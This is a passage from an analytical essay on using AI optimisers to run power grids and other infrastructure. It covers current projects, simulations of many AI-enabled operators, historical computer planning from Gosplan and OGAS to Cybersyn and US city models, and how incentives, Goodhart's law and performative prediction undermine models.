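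Volta's most ambitious part is the Grand Optimiser, which NESO is designing with Tapestry, a project of Alphabet's innovation lab X. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, it will define how several solvers, for energy, reserves and other services, work together. NESO lists the project's products as a design, an architecture plan, a roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. Under the roadmap in Ahmadi's *Volta programme*, the prediction and scheduling programs would run in "shadow" in the control room during 2026, meaning alongside the engineers without controlling anything, and a complete system would follow in 2027. In June 2026 NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) still described Volta as an aid to real-time decisions. The finished system would be at level 2 if engineers approved its instructions. The architecture includes control signals as an output, so NESO could later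 move the system to level 3 without starting again.

The American projects are at a similarly early stage. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, several of which concern the grid. The trade magazine POWER reports that Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said his teams have trained models on voltages, power flows and frequencies to estimate how a grid will behave without solving the physical equations from scratch each time. He said that studies of whether a data centre can connect to the grid, which now take months or years, can run "literally in minutes", with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

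These are a developer's claims, and the two figures probably measure different things. A thousandfold cut in a six-month study would leave more than four hours. Much of the six months may also be spent collecting data and waiting in a queue, which a faster model would not shorten. The speed could still be very useful. Hamann says operators now examine only a handful of the billions of situations that could arise, and a learned model could sort through far more and pick out the worrying ones for engineers to check against the full equations. Both speeding up studies and sorting situations in this way count as advice, at level 1.

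Siemens Energy leads a Genesis project that comes closer to operation. Its program would look for ways to relieve an overloaded line by switching other parts of the grid, then rank the safe options by risk and operators' preferences. The first phase is to produce a prototype and compare it with conventional calculations. Siemens Energy told POWER that operators would review every recommendation before anyone acted on it, so this project is also level 1.

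China's reported deployments are further along, though the evidence comes from state media and the companies themselves. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a model that a hydropower company introduced in July for a 10-gigawatt group of hydro, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River. A company official said it had cut the time needed to analyse river flow and draw up an operating plan from 1–2 hours to about 10 minutes, and had made flow forecasts about 5% more accurate. Xinhua also lists dispatch among the platform's functions, but the gains it reports are in forecasting and planning, at levels 1 and 2.

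In another Xinhua article, *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火*, Lu (卢, 2026) describes an AI system that runs the exhaust-gas cleaning equipment at a coal-fired unit in Anhui province, with up to 99% of the control automatic. This counts as level 3, but only for one part of one plant. Lu also reports a claim by State Grid, the largest Chinese grid company, that AI has made its simulations of different operating plans more than ten times as efficient.

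State Grid's Sichuan branch told Lu that its staff check such programs by comparing each forecast with the results of other algorithms, the model's recent performance and past days with similar weather. An independent system must also confirm core calculations that affect trading or dispatch. This confirmation matters more as AI gets faster, because a person with ten minutes to review a plan can't redo the calculation. The climate scientist Chen Deliang adds that long droughts, heatwaves and spells without wind or sun are the most dangerous conditions for a power system, and that AI is most likely to go wrong in them because it has few past examples to learn from. Staff also have few similar past days to compare forecasts with in those conditions, which makes that comparison least useful.

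AI has more freedom on the customers' side of the meter, where one mistake does less damage. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates many small batteries, cars and appliances so that a grid operator can treat them as one. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts by June 2026, according to the National Energy Administration. At one charging station in Chengdu, drivers can already sell power back manually, for 2 or 3 yuan a kilowatt-hour at peak times this summer. The plan is for AI to eventually choose when to sell, within limits on range and battery charge that each driver sets. Drivers would consent to this automatic control and be paid for the power.

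National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, reports a trial of the same idea at a London data centre in December 2025. Over five days the centre received more than 200 simulated requests to change its consumption. Software from Emerald AI met every request, changing consumption by up to 40% without interrupting critical work. The trial involved only 96 processors, and the account is National Grid's own. It is still a useful example of layering, because the requests specified only a number of megawatts and local software decided how to deliver them.

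Simulations suggest that the benefits of AI vary considerably between uses. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a very cold week in Europe. In the simulation, AI that trimmed heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly affected prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

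Operators may be cautious partly because they lack clear rules. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expected standards to lag behind its use. They suggest that how much to automate should depend on the consequences of an error. A program that writes energy reports for customers can work largely alone, while one that controls protection equipment may need a conventional fallback and a way for people to take over.

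### Learning agents on simulated networks

Researchers have given AI much more control in simulation. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Each entrant's program operates a simulated grid as demand and generation change and lines fail. It can switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations and change generators' output. The run ends if the grid collapses. The best entries have completed many of the test scenarios, but not all. Many of these entries acted only when a line neared its limit, and then simulated a shortlist of possible actions before choosing one. On a real grid, such a program would be at level 3.

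Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, set out the mathematics. At each step t the network is in a state sₜ, the program takes an action aₜ, and it receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ). Over H steps, it tries to learn the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

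E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)],

where E is the average over everything that might happen. The reward takes the place of the objective function, and people still have to write it. A program whose reward depends only on avoiding blackouts will learn nothing about keeping costs down.

The paper sets the direction for AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic whose contributors include staff of RTE and of the German and Swiss railways. The project simulates power grids with Grid2Op, trains with Flatland and aircraft with BlueSky. Its goals include programs that learn together with human operators and autonomous programs that work under human supervision, which would cover levels 1 to 3. Because the simulators are separate, a program trained in one would learn nothing about how its decisions affect the other two sectors.

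Training in simulation lets a program make thousands of mistakes without cutting anyone off. But its success depends on how closely the simulator matches the real network, and the results so far give little evidence of how the program would handle a fault the simulator's designers had not thought of. For problems with several programs, Mussi and colleagues consider only the cooperative case, in which the programs' rewards all align, but companies on a real grid often have conflicting interests.

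### What happens when many operators use AI

RAND has modelled companies with their own interests. In Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, the players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much to take on behalf of groups of customers. The game comes from an earlier paper by other researchers. A generator that produces P receives

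−(αP² + βP) − λ|D|,

where α and β determine its costs and D is the gap between the power people use, including losses, and the power that all the generators produce. The penalty λ is large, so everyone loses heavily when supply and demand do not match. An aggregator gains from supplying its customers and pays the same penalty. Social welfare is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

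Each round of the simulation goes as follows:

1. Communication faults cut some players off at random.
2. The simulation picks one player. If a fault has cut that player off, it keeps its old plan.
3. Otherwise it chooses a new one. Its chance of choosing action a, with payoff u(a), is exp(T·u(a)) divided by the sum of exp(T·u) over all its available actions.
4. Everyone else keeps their previous plans, and the next round begins.

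A higher T makes the best action more likely. If T = 1 and a player has two options, worth 10 and 8, it chooses the better one 88% of the time. Every player therefore makes a poor choice now and then.

Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages and called them AI-enabled:

- Choice: they could consider every possible action, while other players could consider only actions close to their current plan.
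- Speed: they got more turns.
- Reliability: they were half as likely to lose their connection.
- Accuracy: they had a higher T, so they chose the best action more often.

The tests covered one advantage at a time, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled players on each side in the main series. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 rounds. When the advantage was speed, reliability or accuracy, welfare rose quickly and then stayed steady. When the advantage was wider choice, welfare climbed towards its highest level, near zero on the model's scale, if only a few players were AI-enabled. With six or more on each side, it climbed faster, but more runs then fell towards a stable, much lower level of around −4.5 million. In the baseline version, where every player has the full range of choices, no run that reached this lower level recovered.

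The reason is that a player with more options can make bigger mistakes. In an invented example, a generator producing 400 megawatts might drop to 50 in one turn if it can consider any output, but only to 380 if it can consider only nearby ones. The next player may be unable to replace the lost 350 megawatts, may be an aggregator when a generator is needed, or may make a mistake of its own. Players with few options acted as a buffer because others could easily make up for their errors. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-enabled players to nearby actions but left them their other advantages, welfare settled at about −970,000, well above −4.5 million. Limiting what a controller may do can therefore protect against large losses, but here it left welfare far below the roughly −15,000 reached in runs with a few unrestricted AI users.

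Tapia and colleagues conclude in their working paper that AI could make a grid work worse if nothing limits its possible actions, a large share of operators use it, and it has some chance of making inefficient decisions. RAND's popular summary instead attributes the problem to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. The paper's explanation is better because the model doesn't include how operators interpret moves.

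The result calls for caution. It comes from one algorithm and one simulated grid, in a working paper without formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's results. The model has no overloaded lines or cascades. It also contains no AI, only players with a longer list of options and the same tendency to err. A real program might simulate a 350-megawatt drop first and reject it, as many entries in the RTE competitions would.

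The model has many AI users and no coordinator, so both sides of the argument over central control can use it. In favour of a central optimiser, Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might recover the lost welfare by having several players change their plans together, which no player can arrange alone. But a single optimiser with unlimited options and some chance of error would meet the first and third conditions by itself, and the second too if it ran the whole grid. Its mistakes could change every plant's output in the same round, with no slower players left to act as a buffer. The simulations did not test this, but they suggest that a central optimiser should operate within narrow limits, at least until its developers know how often it makes large mistakes.

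### Models that cover several sectors

Some computer models cover power, water and transport together, but governments use them to decide what to build. The first version of Britain's planning model, NISMOD, for example, couples national models of energy, transport, water supply and solid waste, according to Hall. A user chooses a scenario for population, economic growth, climate and technology, then a strategy. The strategy can be a fixed list of projects, a set of rules for when to build, or an optimisation problem.

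NISMOD was designed for planning infrastructure, not operating it. It estimates demand for road and rail travel by local authority district and demand for water by supply zone. This is enough detail to show that a region will need another reservoir, but not enough to choose which pump to start. It also concentrates on the links between sectors that matter for planning, such as power stations' need for cooling water. Electricity generation accounts for 40% of the water taken from non-tidal rivers and lakes. People decide what to build, so NISMOD stays at level 1 even when it runs an optimisation.

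NESO plans for electricity, gas and other forms of energy together, and considers their links with water, transport and telecommunications, but it balances only electricity in real time. None of the cases here reaches level 4. The London data centre comes closest, because a signal from the grid changed how much computing a business in another sector did, but each side kept its own software and objective.

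The UK government has described a scenario closer to level 4, in which AI programs represent every power station, battery and flexible appliance, and coordinate continuously to prevent bottlenecks. An automatic optimisation layer runs simulations over periods from milliseconds to decades, while people set the goals and limits. The scenario is mainly about energy, but it touches on transport by including electric cars. Even here, the programs coordinate across the whole system but carry out their decisions locally. The government says that the scenario is neither a prediction nor a preferred future, and it has asked companies, regulators and consumer groups to say by November 2026 how to introduce such autonomy safely.

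## What happened when governments tried to plan by computer

No government has yet run its infrastructure with one AI system, but several tried to plan factories or cities with computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Four attempts come up often in arguments about central planning: Soviet economic planning, the Soviet network project OGAS, Chile's Project Cybersyn, and the large computer models of American cities. None achieved what its designers hoped. Modern AI changes the outlook a great deal if slow machines were the reason, but much less if the reason was false reports or political resistance.

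### Soviet planning

Each year Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee, had to match supply and demand for thousands of raw materials and manufactured goods, according to the encyclopedia article *Material Balances*. Planners listed the sources and uses of each good and adjusted the plan until the totals matched. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, the data scientist Said (2016) reports that they did the arithmetic by hand through the 1960s. Said drew on a 1973 study by the economist Michael Ellman and on a historical novel.

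The arithmetic was hard because every correction made others necessary. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal wears out 0.2 tonnes of steel. The planners decide to give builders another 100 tonnes of steel:

1. The steelworks need 50 more tonnes of coal.
2. The mines need 10 more tonnes of steel to dig it, so the steelworks have to make 110.
3. Those 10 tonnes take 5 more tonnes of coal, which takes another tonne of steel, and so on.

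The corrections settle at about 111 tonnes of steel and 56 of coal. In an idealised version of the procedure, *Aggregation for Material Balances* writes each round as

Xₜ = A·Xₜ₋₁ + D,

where X lists the output targets, and A and D are the inputs and final goods in the equation that Samothrakis's desktop computer solved. Enough rounds lead to the same answer.

Said writes that Soviet planners typically stopped after the first step, raising the targets of the direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers. In the example, they would order 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, but the mines would use 10 tonnes of the steel, leaving the builders only 90. Across a whole economy, such gaps left factories idle for lack of materials.

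The planners also simplified the problem by often tracking only the 10,000 most important of hundreds of thousands of goods. When an untracked good ran short, factories that depended on it could wait months. Steel tubes came in thousands of types, but the planners balanced only the total tonnage of a few broad classes. Thick tubes made up the tonnage most easily, so thin ones were always scarce. In their review of Western research, Markevich and Gregory likewise describe a planning process that was confusing, often late, and centralised for relatively few commodities.

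A modern computer would make most of these shortcuts unnecessary. It could follow each correction to the end and count every type of tube separately. Soviet planning by hand is therefore poor evidence about what a computer could do.

The steel industry is a better test, because Soviet economists did use Kantorovich's linear programming there. About 60,000 customers wanted 10,000 types of product from 500 producers, and some producers were much better than others at making certain types. The programme had to calculate how much of each type each producer should make, and a larger version could include transport costs. Even without transport, there were up to five million combinations of producer and product.

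Said calls the improvements modest, but he does not blame a lack of computing power. The economists could work only in a few narrow parts of the economy, so they could not extend their plans to the suppliers. Administrators set the value of each commodity without any clear principle, so the economists were optimising objectives that made little sense. Officials also blocked some of the results for political reasons. For example, they kept certain cement plants open even though calculations showed that the plants were too inefficient or too far from their customers to be worth running.

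Defenders of planning put more of the blame on computing. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott accepts that poor data and backward machines held back Soviet linear programming, but considers the amount of calculation required more significant. He may be right about a plan for the whole economy, but in the steel industry the calculation was manageable and the gains were still small.

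The data were bad even when nobody was lying. Ellman's book quotes a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling. Producers also had good reasons to lie, and did. According to P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*, they hid some of their capacity so that they could meet their targets more easily. A factory that could make 120 tractors, for example, was safer if Moscow believed it could make 100. The same source says producers asked for more materials than they needed. Managers also hoarded materials because deliveries were unreliable, which presumably made deliveries less reliable for everyone else.

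In a popular anecdote, Soviet factories made tiny nails when their target was a number of nails, and enormous ones when it was a weight. The story may be apocryphal, but the shortage of thin tubes arose the same way. Both illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

### A national network that was never built

In the early 1960s, Soviet researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, proposed to replace much of this paperwork with a computer network called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. Its mission was "saving the entire command economy by a computer network", according to an extract in e-flux from the historian Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*. The main promoter was Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv. He wanted a main computer centre in Moscow,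 as many as 200 regional centres in large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

Glushkov never got his national network. Many ministries and factories installed their own computers, but these mostly could not exchange data. The publisher's summary of Peters's book at the MIT Press Bookstore attributes the failure to "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, bureaucrats, and others". A review in Technology and Society gives the same explanation and also cites corruption.

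The ministries stood to lose a lot from a shared network, which would have let outsiders see what resources each ministry had and how well it used them. Whoever ran the network would also have gained power over the rest, and the Finance Ministry and the Central Statistical Administration competed for that role. When the Politburo, the party's top committee, discussed the plan in 1970, the finance minister opposed it, and the leadership settled for a much smaller project.

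If Shalizi is even roughly right that computing an optimal plan for the Soviet economy would take a thousand years on a 2012 desktop, OGAS could not have done it on the computers of its time. It could have delivered reports faster and more consistently, which would have been useful. But since nobody ever ran it, we can learn from its history about the politics of building such a system, but not about how well one would work.

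That evidence does apply to infrastructure. A water company may not want to share its data on leaks and spare capacity with a central optimiser, because the data affect what its regulator lets it charge. A government can require the company by law to share them, but the Soviet leadership did not force its ministries to cooperate, even though it had far more power over them than most governments have over private companies.

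### Cybersyn in Chile

Peters told the website CaMP Anthropology that the designers of OGAS imagined it as a nervous system for their nation, somewhat as the British consultant Stafford Beer did with his project in Chile. Beer was known for applying cybernetics to managing companies. In July 1971 he received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, the Chilean state development agency. President Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over industries faster than it could manage them, and Flores wanted Beer's advice.

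Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, pieced together the history of the resulting Project Cybersyn from letters and interviews with the people involved. It had four parts:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Connect every nationalised firm to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages | The only part in regular use |
| Cyberstride | Find unusual changes in production figures and predict trends | First printout in March 1972 from a temporary version |
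| CHECO | Simulate the effects of economic policies | Experiments only |
| Operations room | Display the results to a group of decision-makers | A prototype with few working functions, finished in December 1972 |

Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the network was cheap because Chile had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed. Computers were much scarcer. The team had access to one mainframe, and moved to another when delays on the first exceeded 48 hours.

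Cyberstride did not try to plan each factory's output. Engineers visited the plants, chose around five important quantities to watch, and set a normal range for each. In an invented example, a cotton mill normally uses between 90 and 110 bales a day. The system would then work like this:

1. The mill reports 100 bales, and the program discards the figure as normal.
2. Another day it reports 80. The program sends a warning to the mill's manager and nobody else.
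3. The manager has a fixed time, say a week, to deal with the problem.
4. If the figure is still abnormal after a week, the warning goes to the committee for the textile industry.
5. If the committee fails too, the warning goes to CORFO's general management, and then to senior officials in the operations room.

Beer thought that the right time limits would give factories as much freedom as the stability of the whole system allowed. A limit of a month would leave the mill largely independent, while a limit of an hour would put officials in Santiago in charge. How centralised the system was therefore depended heavily on the time limits, which its designers could change.

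Little of this ran as closed-loop control. Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each firm could send its data only once a day, and the team had to keep reminding managers to do it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the figures through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the factories' managers. This skipped step 2, which was supposed to protect the managers' independence. Cybersyn also didn't operate any machinery, so it was at level 1 on the scale used here.

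Chile's Project Cybersyn was most useful in an emergency it wasn't designed for. In October 1972, about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike and threatened to bring down the government. Officials used the project's telex network to find out where fuel and materials were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks they still had. The network carried around 2,000 messages a day, and it helped because people at both ends could act on them. A CORFO official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of the strike. The government survived, and Medina concludes that the telex lines proved more valuable to it than the mainframe's processing power.

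Afterwards CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on the economy. The data were several days old, but earlier statistics had taken six months to collect. By May 1973 the system covered, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised industries, and those it covered earned half of the sector's revenue.

### Whether Cybersyn was central planning

Allende asked Beer to make Cybersyn decentralising and anti-bureaucratic, and to give workers a part in running it. Beer wanted workers to model their own factories, and gave the operations room large buttons instead of keyboards so that anyone could use it. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says the purpose of Cybersyn was to let "powerful men" make decisions about production, labour and transport, which is close to the opposite of what Beer intended. The article's view is the common one, and British magazines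 were already making similar criticisms in 1973.

In practice, the project departed from his intentions. Engineers often talked down to the workers or dealt only with their managers, and most workers never knew the system existed. Allende said that his government would always favour a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to its plans. A member of the team wrote to Beer that people accepted the work only as a tool for "more effective traditional management".

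Cybersyn was designed to delegate control, but in practice it became a faster way to report to the centre. Benadof's office caused this just by leaving out a step; the telex machines and mainframe stayed the same. Beer warned in 1973 that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if somebody separated them from the rest of the system, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build something similar. A central optimiser that promises local operators independence would need to guarantee it in a way that is harder to remove, for example by giving them physical control of their own equipment.

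The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn. Officers tried to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room. The project had lasted less than two years, so nobody knows how well a finished version would have worked.

Some of its limits were visible before the coup. The factory models tracked flows of materials and goods, as well as things like absenteeism. They left out inflation, hoarding and the loss of foreign credit, problems that the United States had helped cause and that were doing more of the damage. Flores came to believe that even a complete system could not deal with them. Support within the factories was also fragile, and the appliance maker MADEMSA dropped the project as soon as a sympathetic manager left. Political conflict was the largest obstacle, followed by missing information. Better computers would have shortened the delays but would not have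 ended the strike or restored foreign credit.

### Computer models of American cities

American planners in the 1960s built large computer models to forecast where people would live, work and travel. The models did not directly control anything, and officials could ignore them. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the planner Douglass Lee argued that the models had achieved essentially none of their goals.

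Lee made seven charges. The models were built to serve too many purposes at once, but were too coarse for the questions officials had. They needed vast amounts of data. Their equations interacted in ways the builders had not noticed, so the models often behaved differently from what the builders claimed. Their intended users could not understand them. Rounding and repeated approximation added errors, and the models cost too much. For every purpose, Lee thought, there was either a cheaper way to achieve it or a more useful question to ask. He advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build something simple.

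Orchard-Hays described growing dissatisfaction with large models in *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, a paper for IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. US government surveys had found that agencies could not make proper use of the models contractors built for them.

New York's fire-station models came much closer to Lee's advice. The New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the research organisation RAND, used them from around 1970 to study where fire companies should go. The question was narrow, the data were fairly good and the computers were fast enough. Two of the researchers, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, found a simple rule for the average distance that an engine travels to a fire:

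distance ≈ k × √(area ÷ number of available engines),

where k depends on the street layout. Suppose that a district covers 16 square miles and k is 0.6. With 16 engines available, the average distance is 0.6 miles. Closing four stations raises it to 0.69 miles, an increase of 15%, which may look like a reasonable price for the savings.

But on a bad night, eight of the 16 engines may already be out at other fires. The average distance to the next fire is then 0.85 miles, and taking away four more engines raises it by 41%, to 1.2 miles. The same closures do far more harm where fires are frequent, and a planner who counts stations instead of available engines will miss the difference.

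The city closed or moved some fire companies in the 1970s, many of them in poor parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn where fires were most frequent. Large areas burned, and the researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blamed the models for much of the damage. They objected that travel time is a bad measure of fire protection, since it does not show how long a fire takes to put out or how many others are burning. Defenders replied that the city was short of money and would have made cuts anyway, and that fires had been increasing for years as landlords abandoned their buildings. The journalist Joe Flood reported that officials used the results selectively and spared some stations in politically influential neighbourhoods.

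Officials' political use of the models explains much about which stations closed, but the models were also flawed. They used travel time as their measure, so a district with many stations close together appeared to have some to spare, even though the stations were often close together because the district had so many fires. A more powerful solver using the same measure would have reached the same conclusion faster. The models also gave officials a technical reason for cuts that they might otherwise have had to defend as a political choice.

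### Which of these failures AI would remove

The arithmetic would no longer be an obstacle, and meters report far more often than once a day. AI could probably also do much of the data cleaning that took up 90% of the Soviet researcher's time.

Deliberately false data are harder to deal with, and meters expose only some of them. If every manager understates capacity by a fifth, a program that learns from their reports will underestimate capacity too, however advanced it is. AI could find suspicious reports by comparing similar sites, but managers would soon learn what gets a report flagged.

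AI best addresses Lee's criticisms about cost and coarse detail. It is less clear that it helps with complexity, since a large learned model is usually harder to understand than the equations that officials could not follow in the 1970s. A modern system can explain its advice in plain language, but officials would still need a way to check that the explanation was correct.

Better AI would do little about the cement plants, the rivalry between Soviet ministries or the choice of which fire stations to spare. An AI system could overrule officials who wanted to keep a cement plant open only if someone had given it the power to close the plant. The officials may also have been right, because a plant can support a whole town, and a programme that counts only the cost of cement ignores the effect of a closure on the town.

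All four cases also make central planning by computer look worse than it is, because people remember them as failures. In the same decades, electricity companies used similarly slow computers to dispatch power stations, and this worked well enough to become standard practice. The companies had meters they could trust, the authority to give instructions and a clear objective. *Planned Economies* counts the choice of objective among the main obstacles to planning an economy, and points out that a firm avoids this obstacle because it is told to maximise profit. A grid operator told to minimise cost avoids it in much the same way, but an optimiser for all five networks would have to decide how many minutes of railway delay are worth an hour of home heating.

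## Why models fail when people respond to them

People notice how a system treats them and change what they do, whereas a gas pipe carries the same flow at a given pressure whether or not an optimiser relies on that fact. An optimiser can therefore start with an accurate model of drivers or households and make the model wrong by acting on it. Better forecasting can solve some versions of this problem, but others would remain even with perfect records of everything people had done.

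### When the policy changes the pattern

In the early 1970s economists had large statistical models that forecast the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare policies. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that success at the first task gave no reason to trust the second. He wrote such a model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

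where y is the state of the economy, x covers government policy and other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. The numbers θ, which economists estimate from past data, summarise how people behave. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ the same. But people had made the decisions behind θ while expecting the old policy. If λ describes the policy, behaviour is really θ(λ), and data from one policy may say little about θ under another.

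Suppose a factory uses 40 megawatts and postpones 10 megawatts of work whenever the electricity price doubles for an hour. From years of data on these one-hour rises, an optimiser estimates that doubling the price frees 10 megawatts. It then doubles the price for a whole winter and frees almost nothing, because the factory's managers postponed work only when they expected cheaper power an hour later. More data on one-hour rises would not have corrected the estimate. Lucas gave a similar example from taxation. When people know that an income tax surcharge is temporary, they keep spending and save less, so a model based on permanent taxes overestimates how much the surcharge will reduce spending.

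He also explained why good forecasts can hide the problem. Forecasters kept re-estimating their models, which kept the forecasts accurate as people's behaviour drifted. A program that retrains every night could likewise predict tomorrow's demand very well and still be badly wrong about how people would respond to a tariff that nobody has tried.

Lucas thought that economists could sometimes predict how behaviour would shift if policy followed rules that people knew and understood. If policy makers didn't explain their decisions, people would work them out only gradually, and outsiders could not forecast their responses. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the behaviour of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". This is hard to do when an optimiser's pricing rule is a large learned model that changes every week.

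How much the critique matters in practice is an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The response of electricity demand to price also looks fairly stable. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) draws on 462 studies with data from 1934 to 2024. Its preferred estimate is that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 1.6% in the short run, with no upward trend in this response over ninety years of changing appliances and tariffs. A planner could reasonably use such a figure for annual consumption, but could not use it to detect the factory moving work from one hour to the next, because total consumption stays the same.

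### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Soviet nail factories are the usual example, and the Texas electricity market is a current one.

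The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, shares out the cost of transmission lines according to how much power each large customer uses when the whole system is at its peak. If C is the total cost, xᵢ is customer i's demand in the peak period and S is everyone's, the customer pays

cᵢ = C × xᵢ / S.

ERCOT bases its transmission charge on a user's demand in one peak hour in each of four summer months, which seems sensible because the lines have to be big enough for the peak. According to *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (2025), the charge was about $66.76 per kilowatt in 2024. A factory that drew 10 megawatts in all four hours would have owed about $668,000. If it had switched off for those four hours and drawn 10 megawatts the rest of the year, it would have owed no transmission charge.

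The lower peak is a real benefit, but it does not reduce the cost of lines that already exist. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers who cannot switch off, possibly including households and small businesses, therefore pay more of that cost. The peak has also become harder to predict since 2024, partly because so many customers are trying to avoid it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even with the best forecasts, customers had to cut their demand ten or more times to be sure of avoiding certain peaks.

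When many customers avoid a forecast peak, they can create a higher one. Suppose they all see a forecast of 90 gigawatts at four o'clock and 100 at five, and 20 gigawatts of the five o'clock demand can move to four. If all of it moves, demand becomes 110 at four and 80 at five. If only a quarter of it moves, demand is 95 in both hours. Zhang and colleagues simulated such customers with data from ERCOT's peak days. When customers responded to what the others had just done, the results were erratic, and the peak sometimes rose when capacity was tight. When they responded to the average of the others' past behaviour, the peak reliably fell. Giving customers different forecasts also helped, which suggests that several mediocre forecasts may work better than one authoritative national forecast.

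### Reasons to overstate need

An optimiser that asks people what they need gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two factories each need 60 megawatts, only 90 are available, and the optimiser divides them in proportion to reported need. Honest reports give each factory 45. If one claims 90, it gets 54 and the other gets 36. The second factory then claims 90 as well, and each gets 45 again. Reported need now exceeds supply by 90 megawatts, although the real shortage is 30, and a planner might build a power station to fill the gap.

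Power station owners can gain by overstating their costs. In the earlier two-plant example, the remote plant produced at £20 per megawatt-hour and the local one at £50. If the operator pays each plant the cost its owner reports, the remote plant's owner can report £49 and still run it at full capacity. Dispatch stays the same, so nothing looks wrong. But the apparent shadow price of the line between the plants falls from £30 to £1, and a planner who relied on it would wrongly conclude that a bigger line was not worth building.

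Economists have designed payments that remove the reason to lie. In the scheme named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, everyone pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Say 10 spare megawatts are worth £500 to a bakery, £300 to a laundry and £200 to a cold store, and only one can have the power. The bakery reports the highest value, gets the power and pays £300, which is what the laundry loses by going without. The bakery's report decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so exaggerating gains it nothing. If the laundry claimed £600, it would win and pay £500 for power worth £300 to it.

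The scheme has limits that matter for a national network:

- If the laundry agrees to stay out, the bakery pays only £200, and the two can split the £100 they have saved.
- The guarantee of honesty generally requires the exact best allocation. A solver that stops within 1% of the optimum, as SHARDLP did, may leave room for a profitable lie.
- A customer who expects this year's report to affect next year's tariff may still lie now.
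- The payments need not add up to the cost of the network.

Inspectors and meters can verify some claims, but people can change their behaviour to alter what a meter records. A programme that pays customers for using less than usual gives them a reason to use more beforehand and so raise their baseline. The readings are then accurate but misleading, because they overstate how much customers normally use.

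### Forecasts that change the traffic

A forecast can also go wrong when everyone is honest. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and traffic forecasts are one of their examples. Suppose that 100 cars a minute would use a road if an app forecast no traffic, and that k cars stay away for each car in the forecast. If the forecast is f, the actual traffic is

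100 − k × f.

The app uses each day's traffic as the next day's forecast, beginning with 50.

| Day | Forecast, k = 0.5 | Actual | Forecast, k = 1.5 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 62.5 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 6.3 | 90.6 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 0 |

When k is 0.5, the forecast settles near 67, where it matches the traffic it causes. When k is 1.5, a forecast of 40 would also come true, but the app's forecasts move away from it because the error grows by half each day. By day 5 the formula gives a negative number, meaning an empty road. From then on the road alternates between empty and full.

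Perdomo and colleagues define the settling point for any model that learns from data. Let θ be the model's settings, D(θ) the distribution of outcomes once people respond to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss when the outcome is z. The model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*).

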